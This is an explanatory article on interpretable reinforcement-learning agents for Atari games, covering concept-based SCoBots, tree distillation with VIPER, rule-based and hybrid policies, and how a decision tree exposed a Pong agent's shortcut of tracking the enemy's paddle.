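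This guarantee covers the formulas but not their inputs. If the object list includes the position of an enemy that has not yet appeared on the screen, the distance to that enemy will reveal information about its position. The rule that sets missing objects to zero is a small exception within the formulas themselves, because the ball's "distance" then also indicates whether a ball is present.

Fixed formulas such as subtraction also need no human labels. *LICORICE*, a method for reinforcement learning agents that learn their concepts, was designed to minimise human labelling but still needed up to 500 labels in three environments and up to 5,000 in two more complex ones. The human work in a SCoBot is writing the rules that find the objects and choosing F.

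The agent can use only the information it has been given. If F lacks a formula but the positions are there, a neural network may be able to work out the relation. If the object list lacks something, no later step can recover it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse et al., 2024) gives the example of Seaquest, in which a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. If the list omits the oxygen bar, no agent that works from it can learn to surface in response to low oxygen. OCAtari's omission of maze walls is a similar case. Some aspects of movement are also unavailable. Calculating acceleration requires three successive positions and a SCoBot keeps two, so it can't tell from them whether a falling object is speeding up.

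Users can add a formula to F at any time, but they first have to notice that one is missing. An agent that plays badly because it lacks a concept looks much like one that needs more training.

### Taking the relations away

Delfosse and colleagues tested whether agents need distances and velocities, which are only differences between positions, by training agents on object properties alone. When the action selector was a neural network, scores fell significantly in only one of the nine games, Seaquest. When it was a decision tree, scores fell in six.

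The explanation lies in what each kind of model can compute. A unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results, so a unit with weight 1 for the paddle's height and −1 for the ball's height computes the difference directly. An ordinary decision tree, called axis-parallel, can only compare one number at a time with a threshold. If D_y is among its inputs, the rule "go up if the ball is higher than the paddle" takes one test:

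```
D_y(player, ball) < 0?   yes: UP   no: DOWN
```

Without D_y, the tree has to divide the ball's possible heights into bands and use a separate threshold for the paddle in each band. With heights from 34 to 190 and four bands, it looks like this:

```
ball.y < 112?
  yes: ball.y < 73?
         yes: player.y > 54?    yes: UP   no: DOWN
         no:  player.y > 93?    yes: UP   no: DOWN
  no:  ball.y < 151?
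         yes: player.y > 132?   yes: UP   no: DOWN
         no:  player.y > 171?   yes: UP   no: DOWN
```

This tree has seven tests and still makes mistakes. If the ball is at 80 and the paddle at 90, the paddle is too low, but the tree moves it further down because 90 is not above 93. Keeping such errors within 8 pixels, half the height of the paddle, takes 10 bands and 19 tests, and keeping them within 2 pixels takes 39 bands and 77 tests. The tree is also harder to interpret, because no threshold means anything by itself and a reader would have to look at all of them to see that they approximate "ball above paddle".

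Kohler and colleagues found the same weakness with a different method for copying neural networks into trees. They trained networks on eight Atari games, using object coordinates as input, and fitted two kinds of tree to each network. Axis-parallel trees, which test one input at a time, never came close to their network's score, even with many tests. Oblique trees could also test the difference between any two inputs, and with 64 nodes they matched or beat the network in six of the eight games. In the team's Pong program, three of the seven comparisons use the height difference between paddle and ball. Delfosse worked on both projects, so the results are not fully independent, but the trees, copying method and code were different.

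Delfosse and colleagues averaged each score in their ablation over only three training runs. For the neural version, they report a loss in Seaquest in the text but describe the removal as harmless in the chart's caption. Their list of concepts for the guided Seaquest agent also contains no relations, so either the test used a different set of concepts or the list is incomplete. The result for trees affects six games and has a clear mechanism, so it is much more convincing than the single case of Seaquest.

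Relations can still matter to neural networks. The transformer that Derstroff and colleagues trained in 2026 did about twice as well with positions and speeds relative to the player as with screen coordinates. A network can represent a subtraction, but it must learn which of its many inputs to subtract, and that may take more experience in some games than in others. The two experiments also used different networks and games, and only the transformer received relative positions in place of screen coordinates.

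The success of oblique trees suggests that F need not be written by hand, since a program could give the tree every possible difference between two inputs. Kohler and colleagues tried this, and the growth in pairs was again a problem, this time with pairs of numbers instead of objects. Seaquest has 172 inputs, which form 14,706 pairs, and in the most crowded games the computer ran out of memory. They then dropped inputs that never change, which reduced Seaquest to 54 inputs, or 1,431 pairs, and made the fitting possible.

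An automatic search can also produce differences with no clear meaning. One test in the resulting Seaquest program subtracts a submarine's earlier horizontal position from a shark's current height. People can still run and check the program, but they can't easily interpret that test. The formulas in a SCoBot never subtract a horizontal position from a vertical one, so each test on a distance corresponds to something a person could point to on the screen.

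## Making the trained policy readable

PPO first trains a SCoBot's action selector as a small neural network on the relations. An algorithm called VIPER then distils the network into a decision tree that imitates its behaviour, and the tree replaces the network as the action selector.

### Why a network comes first

PPO cannot train an ordinary decision tree directly. It improves a policy in many tiny steps, each based on how the probability of a move would change if a parameter changed slightly. The parameters of a tree are thresholds. Moving one from −20 to −20.1 usually changes nothing, because no recorded state lies between the two values, but occasionally it flips the move in several states at once. The choice of which number to test can't change gradually.

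Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to copy a finished network. They compared it with a method that retrains a tree at every step without a network to copy, using cart-pole, a standard task in which a cart has to balance a pole. After 200,000 rounds of practice, the direct method had reached about 104 of 200 possible points. VIPER reached all 200 with a tree containing a single test. Their explanation is that networks do better than simpler models because networks are easier to train, not because they can represent more. On this view, a good tree often exists, but a network is needed to find the strategy.

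Delfosse and colleagues give another reason for using ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They cite a proof that ReLU networks are equivalent to decision trees. Each unit is either on or off, and for any fixed pattern of on and off units the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so one could write it as a tree whose tests determine which units are on. But two layers of 64 units could have up to 2¹²⁸ patterns, and the tests would involve weighted sums of all the inputs, so nobody could read the tree. VIPER instead builds a much smaller tree that only approximates the network.

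### How VIPER builds the tree

The obvious way to copy a network is to record its games and fit a tree that predicts its moves. But the tree will make small mistakes, and these lead to situations that the network never got into, such as a paddle lagging far behind the ball. The recording contains no examples of what to do there. VIPER therefore also collects examples from the tree's own games, an idea it takes from an earlier algorithm, DAGGER. It works as follows:

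1. The trained network plays some games, and VIPER stores every state together with the network's move.
2. VIPER draws a training set from the stored examples, picking states more often if a wrong move there would be costly. CART, a standard tree-building algorithm, fits a tree to this set.
3. The new tree plays some games. For every state it reaches, VIPER looks up the move the network would have made and stores that move instead of the tree's.
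4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, for 80 rounds of 10 games each in the Pong experiment.
5. VIPER tests all the trees and keeps the best one, which need not be the last.

The weight of a state in step 2 is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward that follows if the agent makes move a in state s and the network chooses every move after that. V(s) is the total if the network also chooses the move in s, and the minimum is over all possible moves. The weight is therefore the reward the agent would lose by making the worst move in that state. If the ball is flying toward the enemy in Pong and every move leads to an expected 0.5 points, the weight is 0 because the tree's choice makes no difference. If the ball is about to pass the paddle, the right move might still lead to 0.5 points and the worst to −0.6, which gives a weight of 1.1.

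Bastani and colleagues use an example to show why counting a policy's disagreements with the expert isn't enough to judge it. A corridor has a large prize behind a door on the left and a slightly smaller one at the right-hand end. The expert walks left and goes through the door. A policy that always goes left disagrees with the expert only at the door, but it walks past the prize and gets nothing. One that always goes right disagrees at almost every step, yet it collects the slightly smaller prize.

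In the paper's version of Atari Pong, the weighting allowed a much smaller tree to reach the same score. The teacher was an agent that had learned Q-values from pixels, while the tree received a few numbers describing the ball and its own paddle. VIPER reached the maximum of 21 points with 769 nodes, counting both tests and final moves (leaves), while unweighted DAGGER needed 7,967. To reach 20 points, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAGGER needed 3,459.

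Later results are less favourable to VIPER. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees are larger than their performance requires. Kohler and colleagues found that weighted and unweighted trees of equal size scored about the same in the original Atari Pong. They suggest this may be because their network was a poor source of Q-values, their trees could test differences between inputs, or they limited the number of leaves instead of the depth.

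### Weights for a network without Q-values

A network trained with PPO outputs a probability for each move and no Q-values, so the formula doesn't apply as it stands. Bastani and colleagues substitute the logarithm of the probability:

Q(s, a) = log π(a | s)

With this substitution, a state's weight becomes log(p_max / p_min), where p_max and p_min are the probabilities of the network's most and least likely moves. If three moves have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, the weight is 0.29. If they have probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, it is 4.6, so VIPER picks the second state about 16 times as often as the first. Delfosse and colleagues distil PPO networks with VIPER and presumably use the same substitution.

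The new weight measures how strongly the network favours one move, which isn't the same as how many points are at stake. The two coincide in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where the agent gets a bonus for keeping its moves random and so favours one move strongly only when that raises its score enough. The SCoBot networks trained with a very small bonus of this kind (a coefficient of 0.01), so the two match only loosely. A network may be nearly certain of a move that has no effect on the score, and VIPER would then use part of the tree to copy that preference.

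### Trees that play and trees that explain

The tree can either replace the network or only explain it. In a SCoBot, the tree replaces the network, so the tests leading to a move are the calculation that produced it. If the tree copies the network imperfectly, the score drops but the explanation is still correct. If the network keeps choosing the moves, what a person learns from the tree holds only where the two would make the same move, and they may differ in the rare situations that matter most.

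Bastani and colleagues found such a disagreement in a toy Pong with one paddle and a wall in place of the enemy, a game simple enough to describe completely in formulas. A network and a 31-node tree copied from it both achieved the maximum score in test games. An automatic theorem prover then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball, though the network did not fail there. The tree would therefore have been a misleading explanation of the network, and it was also faulty as an agent. The researchers repaired it by adding one test at the top that selects a safer move in that region, and the prover confirmed in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses. They could not tell whether the network had faults elsewhere.

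This kind of proof needs the rules of the game as formulas, which were not available for Atari Pong. They instead checked a weaker property, how far the inputs can shift before the move changes. This took under three seconds per state for the 769-node tree. For a neural network, a leading verification tool took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

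A distilled copy may play worse than the network it replaces. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that distilled trees perform poorly whenever a tree is a bad fit for the expert. Grandien and colleagues measured such losses in SCoBots, using ECLAIRE to distill the network into a set of IF–THEN rules that vote on the move. With perfect object data and all relations, the network scored 17.4 in Pong and the rules scored 4.8. After people removed unneeded relations, the network scored 19.0 and the rules 15.0. In Boxing, with all relations, the loss was small (93.0 for the network and 91.2 for the rules). Each figure is an average of only five episodes, but the drop of nearly 13 points in Pong is too large to attribute to chance.

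### How large a tree a person can follow

A decision tree of depth d needs at most d tests to choose a move, but it can have up to 2^d leaves. Following one decision is therefore much easier than understanding the whole strategy. At depth 10, a reader can check the ten or fewer tests behind a move, but the tree may contain 1,024 paths.

Bastani and colleagues' perfect Pong tree has 385 leaves, and one they trained to control a simulated running robot has 9,757 nodes. Kohler and colleagues call such trees explainable but not interpretable. A reader can list the tests that led to a move but can't work through the tree in their head to predict what it will do next. Going from 20 to 21 points in Pong took six times as many nodes, so someone who wants to read the agent may prefer the smaller tree that scores 20.

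Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, print a Pong tree with 31 tests and 32 leaves as an example of a policy that is too long to read. The average path has about six tests and the longest has ten. Four of the tests are redundant because both outcomes lead to the same move. They attribute the tree to a SCoBot, but it more likely comes from a method like Kohler and colleagues', because some of its tests subtract a horizontal position from a vertical one, which the SCoBot formulas never do. Either way, Pong is among the simplest Atari games, and Delfosse and colleagues themselves list shallower trees among their plans for future work.

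### Trees as editable programs

INTERPRETER, a method by Kohler and colleagues, limits the size of the tree from the start. It begins with a PPO network trained on object coordinates, then runs ten rounds of unweighted DAGGER, each adding 10,000 steps of play, and caps the number of leaves in each tree. It then turns the best tree into a Python program of nested if-statements and merges branches that lead to the same move. This takes a few minutes on a laptop processor. The programs have between 16 and 64 nodes, and even those with 16 outscored the PPO networks they imitate in Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders.

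One Pong program scored 15.5 points. Part of it looks like this, with the joystick moves translated into paddle movements:

```
if player.y - ball.y <= -0.59:
    if ball.x <= -0.61:                 go up
    elif player.y - ball.y <= -0.81:    go down
    else:                               stay
```

Small values of y are near the top of the screen, so the first line covers cases where the paddle is roughly above the ball. The paddle goes up if the ball is still on the enemy's side. Otherwise, it goes down if it is far enough above the ball. Anyone who can read code can follow these rules, but can't tell from them why moving away from a distant ball should help. The thresholds aren't in pixels because the program rescales all positions.

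People can edit these programs without retraining anything. In Seaquest, the goal in the manual is to rescue divers, but the points come from shooting enemies. Adding one line at the top of the program, which sends the submarine up when a diver's position is above zero, raised the share of cases in which it saved at least one diver from 18.6% to 98.5%. In Tennis, no program of up to 64 nodes matched the network. The researchers made two 32-node programs, one for each side of the net, and added a line that switches between them. This combination outscored the single 64-node program.

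They also asked 19 machine learning practitioners to rate four Pong policies from 0 to 10. INTERPRETER scored highest for explainability, interpretability and trust, ahead of NUDGE (a method based on logic rules), a SCoBot, and INSIGHT, whose policies are long polynomials. This is weak evidence because participants were told that they did not have to read the policies carefully, and the questionnaire recorded their impressions without testing whether they could predict a move. The SCoBot policy was also a long list of rules rather than a tree.

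### Weighted logic rules

NUDGE, which a team including Delfosse and Shindo presented in 2023, writes the policy as rules in first-order logic, the kind of logic that can make statements about "an enemy" without naming a particular one. One of its Seaquest rules amounts to this:

fire right ← an enemy is visible, is at the same depth and is to the right, and the submarine is facing right

People first define the conditions, such as "same depth" or "close by", and write a function for each that turns object positions into a degree of truth between 0 and 1. A trained PPO network then guides a search for useful rules, and further training gives each rule a weight.

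A rule about "an enemy" applies to every shark and submarine on the screen, while a tree needs separate tests for Shark 1 and Shark 2, so the list of rules doesn't have to grow as the game gets more crowded. But the conditions can be partly true, so several rules can support different moves at once. To work out which move wins, a reader has to compare the rules' weights and degrees of truth, rather than follow a single path as in a tree. The full Seaquest policy has 16 rules with 46 conditions. It covers what a beginner would need to know, including when to surface, how to line up a shot and how to dodge, but it plays no better than random.

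### Mixing rules with a network

Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, give a reason for results like this: low-level reactions such as aiming and dodging are hard to write down as rules. Their agent therefore has a rule-based policy, which reads the object list, and an ordinary network, which receives the pixels. It mixes their probabilities for each move:

π(s) = β × π_network(pixels) + (1 − β) × π_rules(objects)

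Readable rules can also set the mixing weight β, which lies between 0 and 1. In Kangaroo, the network's share increases when a monkey or coconut is nearby, and the rules' share increases when the surroundings are empty. The rules then handle navigation, for example "go right if the ladder is to the right and on the same floor" (weight 0.74).

The language model GPT-4o wrote the rules, the conditions and the code that evaluates them, after receiving a description of the task and an example from NUDGE. PPO then trained the rule weights, the network and the mixing weight together. To keep training from switching one part off, the method includes the term

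R = −β log β − (1 − β) log(1 − β)

which is 0.69 when both parts have equal shares and only 0.06 when one has 99%. The researchers deliberately did not tell GPT-4o that the player can punch monkeys in Kangaroo, shoot in Seaquest or jump over barrels in Donkey Kong, so the network had to learn these skills.

BlendRL scored higher than every agent it was compared with, but only part of its policy is readable. In Seaquest, the agent relied mostly on its rules early in training and more on the network as it reached stages with more enemies, so the readable share shrank as play became more dangerous. Shindo and colleagues use saliency maps to explain the network's share, which brings back the original problem for those decisions.

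### Rules that choose between skills

Emunds and colleagues take the division further with an agent called NEXUS. Readable rules select only which skill to use, and a separate neural network carries out each skill. In Seaquest, the rules are to surface if oxygen is low or all divers are aboard, otherwise fight if an enemy is close, otherwise rescue a diver if there is one, and otherwise fight.

GPT-4o used the game's manual to propose the skills, the rules and a reward formula for each skill. The researchers then corrected thresholds, priorities and rewards by hand. The skills learn from the same games with a form of Q-learning, so the network for rescuing divers improves even while another skill is active. In a second version, several conditions can hold at once, and the agent uses learned values to choose among the permitted skills. This makes the agent more flexible, but its final choice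 is no longer fully readable.

Emunds and colleagues measure readability by counting the conditions a reader has to check. Their NEXUS rules have four conditions, and an average decision takes three checks, compared with 23.6 for NUDGE by their calculation. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the NUDGE figure assumes that a reader checks every condition of a failed rule, even after finding a false one. If the reader stopped at the first false condition, the average could be as low as 10. NUDGE's policy also covers every joystick move, whereas the NEXUS count leaves out the networks that aim and steer. With NEXUS, a reader can tell that the submarine is fighting and what reward the fighting skill learned from, but not why the submarine moved left.

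### The scores

Two papers compare several of these agents in Kangaroo and Seaquest. Shindo and colleagues give human-normalised scores, and Emunds and colleagues give points:

| Agent | Kangaroo, normalised | Seaquest, normalised | Kangaroo, points | Seaquest, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO network | 26 | 15 | 550 | 915 |
| SCoBot | 150 | 52 | 2,777 | 1,055 |
| INTERPRETER | 64 | 21 | – | – |
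| NUDGE | 112 | −4 | 1,522 | 47 |
| BlendRL | 474 | 95 | 1,956 | 2,139 |
| NEXUS, rules only | – | – | 1,030 | 2,229 |

The PPO network received pixels in the first paper and object data in the second. The SCoBot points are the ones Delfosse and colleagues published for their unguided agents.

The two halves of the table are inconsistent. With the reference values that Delfosse and colleagues use, BlendRL's 1,956 points in Kangaroo would normalise to about 64, not 474, and its 2,139 points in Seaquest to about 10, not 95. Emunds and colleagues ran their own agents on JAX rewrites of the games, and differences in version and training length may explain some of the discrepancy. The SCoBot figure for Seaquest is also doubtful. Shindo and colleagues list 52, but the points in the SCoBot paper normalise to about 12 for the guided agent and 5 for the unguided one.

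NEXUS scores low in Kangaroo partly because an agent can collect many points by punching monkeys on the lowest floor, while NEXUS has a separate skill for climbing. The rules-only version of NEXUS completed 84% of the level on average, compared with 33% for the PPO network. NUDGE and BlendRL exceeded 100% because they sometimes continued into the next level.

Delfosse and Kersting co-authored the papers on all these methods except INSIGHT and VIPER, so most of the comparisons come from one research group and its collaborators. The figures are enough to show that readable policies can compete with a standard PPO network in these two games, but not to rank the readable forms against each other.

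## Reading the agent's decisions and finding the Pong shortcut

The decision tree in a SCoBot chooses each move through a short chain of tests on named numbers. A person can pause the game, look up the numbers and repeat the calculation by hand. Delfosse and colleagues did this for single frames of several games. The tests made sense in Skiing but not in Pong, and when the researchers looked for an explanation, they found a flaw that pixel agents share.

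### Following one decision in Skiing

In Skiing, the player steers a skier down a slope and has to pass between pairs of flags. For one frame the tree's move is RIGHT, and the test that leads to it is

D_x(player, left flag) > 15

The left flag is therefore more than 15 pixels to the skier's right, and the gap between the flags is even further right. The skier is about to miss the gate, so steering right is the correct move.

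The full path contains more tests. The conference poster by Delfosse and colleagues shows several of them, which concern the skier's orientation and horizontal velocity, the height of the left flag on the screen and the position of the right flag. The move depends on every test on the path, so "Right, because the left flag is more than 15 pixels away" applies only to states that also pass the earlier tests. The tree may output a different move for a skier who is just as far from the flag but already turning.

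The Skiing agent was apparently guided with a shorter list of concepts and an extra reward for approaching the flags, so its sensible use of the flags is partly due to that guidance. The trees for Pong and Kangaroo came from unguided agents.

Reading a path also takes some knowledge of how the software fills in its numbers. In the Kangaroo frame, the agent punches after the test D_x(player, nearest monkey) < 7. The poster explains that the distance is positive and small, so the monkey is just to the right. The test alone doesn't establish this, because a monkey 50 pixels to the left has a distance of −50 and also passes. Another test on the poster checks whether the second monkey's horizontal position is greater than 0. Any monkey on the screen passes, and the software enters zeros for a missing one, so the test probably separates states with a second monkey from states without one.

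### An odd test in Pong

For the Pong frame, the move is UP and the test that leads to it is

D_y(enemy, player) > 8

In other words, the player's paddle moves up because it is more than 8 pixels below the enemy's paddle. That is a strange reason, because to return the ball a paddle has to be where the ball arrives, wherever the opponent is. Delfosse and colleagues concluded that the agent was largely ignoring the ball.

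The qualification "largely" is needed because the same path on the poster also includes four tests on the vertical distance between the ball and the player's paddle, with thresholds of −3, 58, 63 and 72 pixels, and one test on the paddle's height. The tree therefore uses the ball to sort states into broad groups. Within a group, however, the move can still change with the enemy's position even when the ball does not move, and a player tracking the ball would not need to test the enemy's position.

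The researchers recognized the test as a mistake because they knew what a Pong player is supposed to do. Nothing in the tree marks it as one, so a reader who had never seen the game might have accepted "move toward the enemy's height" as good strategy.

### Why the enemy's paddle works as a cue

The researchers then watched the enemy more closely and found that the game moves the enemy's paddle up and down after the ball, with a small delay. To measure how closely it follows, Delfosse and colleagues let an agent press random buttons for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of ball and enemy in every tenth frame, which gives 10,000 pairs of numbers. They computed three correlation coefficients:

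| Coefficient | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | How close the pairs are to a straight line | 99.6% |
| Spearman | The same, after replacing each height by its rank | 99.5% |
| Kendall | How often two frames put the ball and the enemy in the same order | 96.4% |

Kendall's coefficient is the share of frame pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. A value of 96.4% means that when the ball is higher in one frame than in another, the enemy's paddle is also higher about 98 times out of 100.

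If the ball's height were spread evenly over 156 pixels, its standard deviation would be 45 pixels. With a Pearson coefficient of 0.996, a straight-line prediction of the ball's height from the enemy's would typically be off by 45 × √(1 − 0.996²), or about 4 pixels. The player's paddle is 16 pixels high, so an agent that copied the enemy's height would usually hit the ball.

These figures come from random play, and the correlation is probably weaker when a good agent plays. A good agent wins points with shots the enemy cannot reach, and the enemy's paddle lags behind the ball on those shots. But the agent's own position hardly matters while the ball is flying away from it, and when the ball comes back, the enemy's paddle is again a good guide to the ball's position. Training on the score therefore does little to favor using the ball over the enemy's paddle.

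It is less clear why the agent would prefer the enemy's paddle. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the paddle is the more reliable signal because the ball flickers on the screen. This may apply to agents that learn from the picture, but it is a weak explanation for a SCoBot, which got its object positions from the console's memory. The ball's coordinates remain there while its image flickers.

A separate project also suggests that flicker is not the explanation. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) trained a small network on a rewritten Pong whose state was six numbers: the heights of the two paddles, and the ball's position and velocity in x and y. The opponent followed the ball, as in the original. The training method removed connections the network did not need, which made it simple enough to inspect, and the researchers found the same flaw even though the agents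 scored a perfect 21. An agent can evidently learn the shortcut even when it has the ball's exact position at every step.

### One state, two rules

Suppose one agent moves its paddle toward the ball's height and another toward the enemy's height, and each stays put when it is within 8 pixels of its target. The 8-pixel threshold is invented for illustration.

| | Enemy follows the ball | Enemy frozen |
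|---|---|---|
| Player's paddle, y | 100 | 100 |
| Ball, y | 80 | 80 |
| Enemy's paddle, y | 82 | 150 |
| Player minus ball | 20 | 20 |
| Player minus enemy | 18 | −50 |
| Move of the agent that tracks the ball | up | up |
| Move of the agent that tracks the enemy | up | down |

In the normal game, both agents go up, and someone watching could not tell which rule each follows. If the enemy's paddle stops at 150, the agent that tracks the enemy goes down and stops at about 142, more than 60 pixels from the ball. The ball and the player's own paddle are in the same places in both columns, so the task is no harder.

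### Hiding the enemy

Delfosse and colleagues ran this kind of test on real agents with HackAtari, a collection of modified Atari games. In its NoEnemy version of Pong, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. The agents had trained only on ordinary Pong, where pixel agents averaged 16.4 points and unguided SCoBots 17.2. With the enemy hidden, both fell to the level of random play, about −21. Pixel agents trained with DQN, an older method that learns a value for each move, failed in the same way.

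The SCoBot's rule explains its failure. When the enemy is missing from the object list, the software presumably records the distance between the enemy and the player's paddle as 0. The test "greater than 8" is then false in every state, so the tree can never reach the UP action at the end of that branch.

The result is harder to interpret for the pixel agents. Atrey and colleagues call a change a "distortion" if it alters the pixels but not the game state, and they warn that a network may not respond meaningfully to an image the game would never produce. Hiding the enemy is such a change. A pixel agent might fail because it used the enemy to locate the ball, or because a Pong screen with one paddle was unlike anything it had seen in training.

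A second modified version, LazyEnemy, avoids most of this difficulty. The enemy stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball, so every object on the screen looks normal and only the link between ball and enemy breaks. *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts*, a page by the TU Darmstadt group behind SCoBots, reports that pixel agents also perform worse against this enemy, which is better evidence that they depend on how the enemy moves.

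The decision tree shows the exact rule that the SCoBot follows. Pixel agents are separate programs without a tree, so for them the tree only suggested what to test. Changing the game showed that pixel agents depend on the enemy, but not what they compute from it. They might combine the heights of the ball and the enemy differently from the SCoBot.

None of these agents needed information about the enemy to play Pong. SCoBots trained without access to it can play both ordinary Pong and NoEnemy. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) got a similar result with a method designed to ignore misleading correlations. Its agent learned from partly masked recordings of a player that kept checking the scoreboard and the opponent's paddle. The agent learned to follow only the ball and to hit it into the corners, where the opponent could not return it.

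### The case for saliency maps

The pixel agents' saliency maps marked the player's paddle, the ball and the enemy's paddle as relevant. The maps correctly showed that the enemy's paddle influenced the agents' moves. Delfosse and colleagues still treat them as a failure, because they suggested that the agents had sensible reasons for those moves.

When the map highlights the enemy, the agent may be looking at the enemy in order to shoot past it, which is good play, or in order to find out where the ball is. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) note in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* that the map leads people to the first explanation, that the agent "understands" it should return the ball behind the enemy. With that explanation available, people had no reason to look for another.

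Using the maps more carefully might have uncovered the shortcut. Atrey and colleagues recommend turning every reading of a map into a claim with three parts: which object is salient, what the agent has learned about it, and what behaviour should result. For Pong, the claim could be that the enemy's paddle is salient, that the agent has learned to estimate the ball's height from it, and that the agent will therefore move to the enemy's height even when the ball is elsewhere. The map would have shown only that the paddle was salient, and a person would have had to think of the other two parts. Freezing the enemy would test the claim directly.

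*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* measures the share of attention an agent gives each object by adding up the saliency of the object's pixels and averaging the sums over a fixed set of frames. In Breakout, agents trained with DQN and a variant of it gave about 60% of their attention to the bricks, while agents trained with PPO and A2C, a related method, gave them about 20%. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN-type agents lost almost their whole score and the PPO and A2C agents kept theirs. Changing the colour of the wall and the score display, which none of the agents attended to much, had no measurable effect.

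The same researchers built a Pong with a second ball that was worth nothing. Agents trained on it still gave some attention to the worthless ball. In 100 controlled trials per agent, the agents could go for either ball. They mostly chose the one that had received more attention, but they still sometimes went for the worthless one. Measuring saliency and testing behaviour together exposed a weakness in pixel agents that was not visible in their scores. A concept tree cannot do that for an existing pixel agent, because the agent has no named concepts to read. Like concept bottlenecks, the method requires people to first define the objects and label their pixels.

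A saliency map cannot display a relation, such as the distance between two objects. Atrey and colleagues found that an impression they got from watching the maps in Amidar was wrong. Enemies seemed to light up more when they came close to the player, which would suggest that the agent notices nearby enemies and avoids them. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies, which was already enough to show that the impression was wrong. When the researchers moved enemies closer or further away, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.04. With a tree-based agent, a reader can search the tree to find out whether it tests the distance to an enemy and, if so, at what threshold.

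### When two concepts are nearly identical

The Pong case also illustrates a weakness of trees, which is that the choice between two similar tests can be close to arbitrary. CART, the algorithm that builds the tree, chooses at each point the test that best sorts the recorded states by move. "The paddle is more than 8 pixels lower than the ball" and "the paddle is more than 8 pixels lower than the enemy's paddle" sort almost all states in the same way, and disagree mainly in states where the distance is close to the threshold. A small number of borderline examples therefore determines which test gets into the tree. Another training run, or a slightly different sample of play, could produce a tree that tests the ball.

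VIPER, which repeats this process and keeps the best of many trees, doesn't solve the problem because it ranks trees by their score in the ordinary game, where both tests lead to about the same score.

The Pong tree uses the enemy, but the network it copied may not have. That network may have relied on the ball, the enemy or a mixture, because copying could introduce a shortcut or remove one. For the same reason, a tree that tests the ball does not prove that the network it copied was sound. The published Pong explanation is a single path from a single tree, and comparing trees from several training runs would show how consistently they use the enemy.

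Dillies and colleagues, a team that includes Delfosse and Kersting, ran into the same difficulty when they tried to recover the rules of Pong itself. Their tool, COMET, is built to find causes. It searches for short formulas that predict how the console's memory changes from one step to the next. They gave it one game played by a person, about 8,000 steps. In the game's program, the enemy goes down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above. Although COMET could read every variable in the game, it instead found that the enemy's speed equals the ball's speed. This is only a correlation, but it holds at the great majority of steps and is a simpler formula than the real rule, so the search selected it.

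The paper proposes two remedies. One is to intervene, for example by changing the ball's speed and checking whether the enemy moves as the formula predicts. The other is to ask a language model which formula is more plausible. Intervention is more dependable because it produces new observations for which the two formulas make different predictions, whereas more data from ordinary play would mostly contain the same coincidence. Dillies and colleagues state that reasoning over named objects does not remove correlations of this kind.

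Named concepts do make it easier to intervene. When "enemy's height" and "ball's height" are separate entries in a list, a person can hold one fixed and vary the other, as in the table above. With a pixel agent, they have to create a realistic image for each combination or modify the game.

### Do people understand more with concepts than with maps?

Hardly anyone has tested whether people find concept policies easier to understand. No published study appears to have given one group an Atari agent's saliency maps and another group a concept-based policy, then compared what the two groups understood. Delfosse and colleagues used no human subjects. The people who found the Pong shortcut had built the system themselves, so we know that an expert can find such a flaw by reading a tree, but we don't know how often other readers would.

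Studies of saliency maps on their own have had mostly discouraging results. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four agents on Ms. Pacman with different goals, which were to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal each agent was pursuing. With saliency maps, people were right 22.5% of the time, slightly less than the 25% expected from guessing, and the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. With short videos of similar situations from the agent's training, people were right 53% of the time. People were generally overconfident, and how well they felt they understood an explanation did not predict their accuracy.

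Earlier results are also weak. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), maps that marked whole objects did not help people predict a Pacman agent's behaviour any better than plain screenshots did. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested how well 124 people understood an agent that played a simple strategy game. People's understanding improved significantly over the control group only when they had both saliency maps and bars showing which kinds of reward the agent expected. The experiment by Greydanus and colleagues with planted hint pixels remains the clearest success for maps.

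The studies on the concept side measure something narrower. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, gave 50 people a decision tree for Ms. Pacman and four game states, asked them to work out the tree's move, and recorded their accuracy, response time and trust. The tree's inputs are 16 unnamed outputs of a neural network, so a typical path checks that feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08, then selects action 7. A person can follow that path correctly without knowing what the agent is responding to. A SCoBot's tree is readable largely because its inputs have names, and without them a reader of the Pong tree could not object to a test on the enemy's paddle.

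The closest thing to a direct comparison of concept-based explanations and saliency maps used a puzzle game. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) had graduate students play a version of Sokoban, in which the player pushes a box to a target. In this version, the player had to turn on a switch before pushing the box, but the students weren't told this. When a student tried to push the box too early, the game stopped, displayed an explanation and restarted. One group got an explanation that used concepts to name the missing condition. The other got a saliency map that always highlighted a region including the switch.

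| | Concept explanation | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23 | 25 |
| Average time to finish | 44 seconds | 134 seconds |
| Average number of steps | 36 | 53 |

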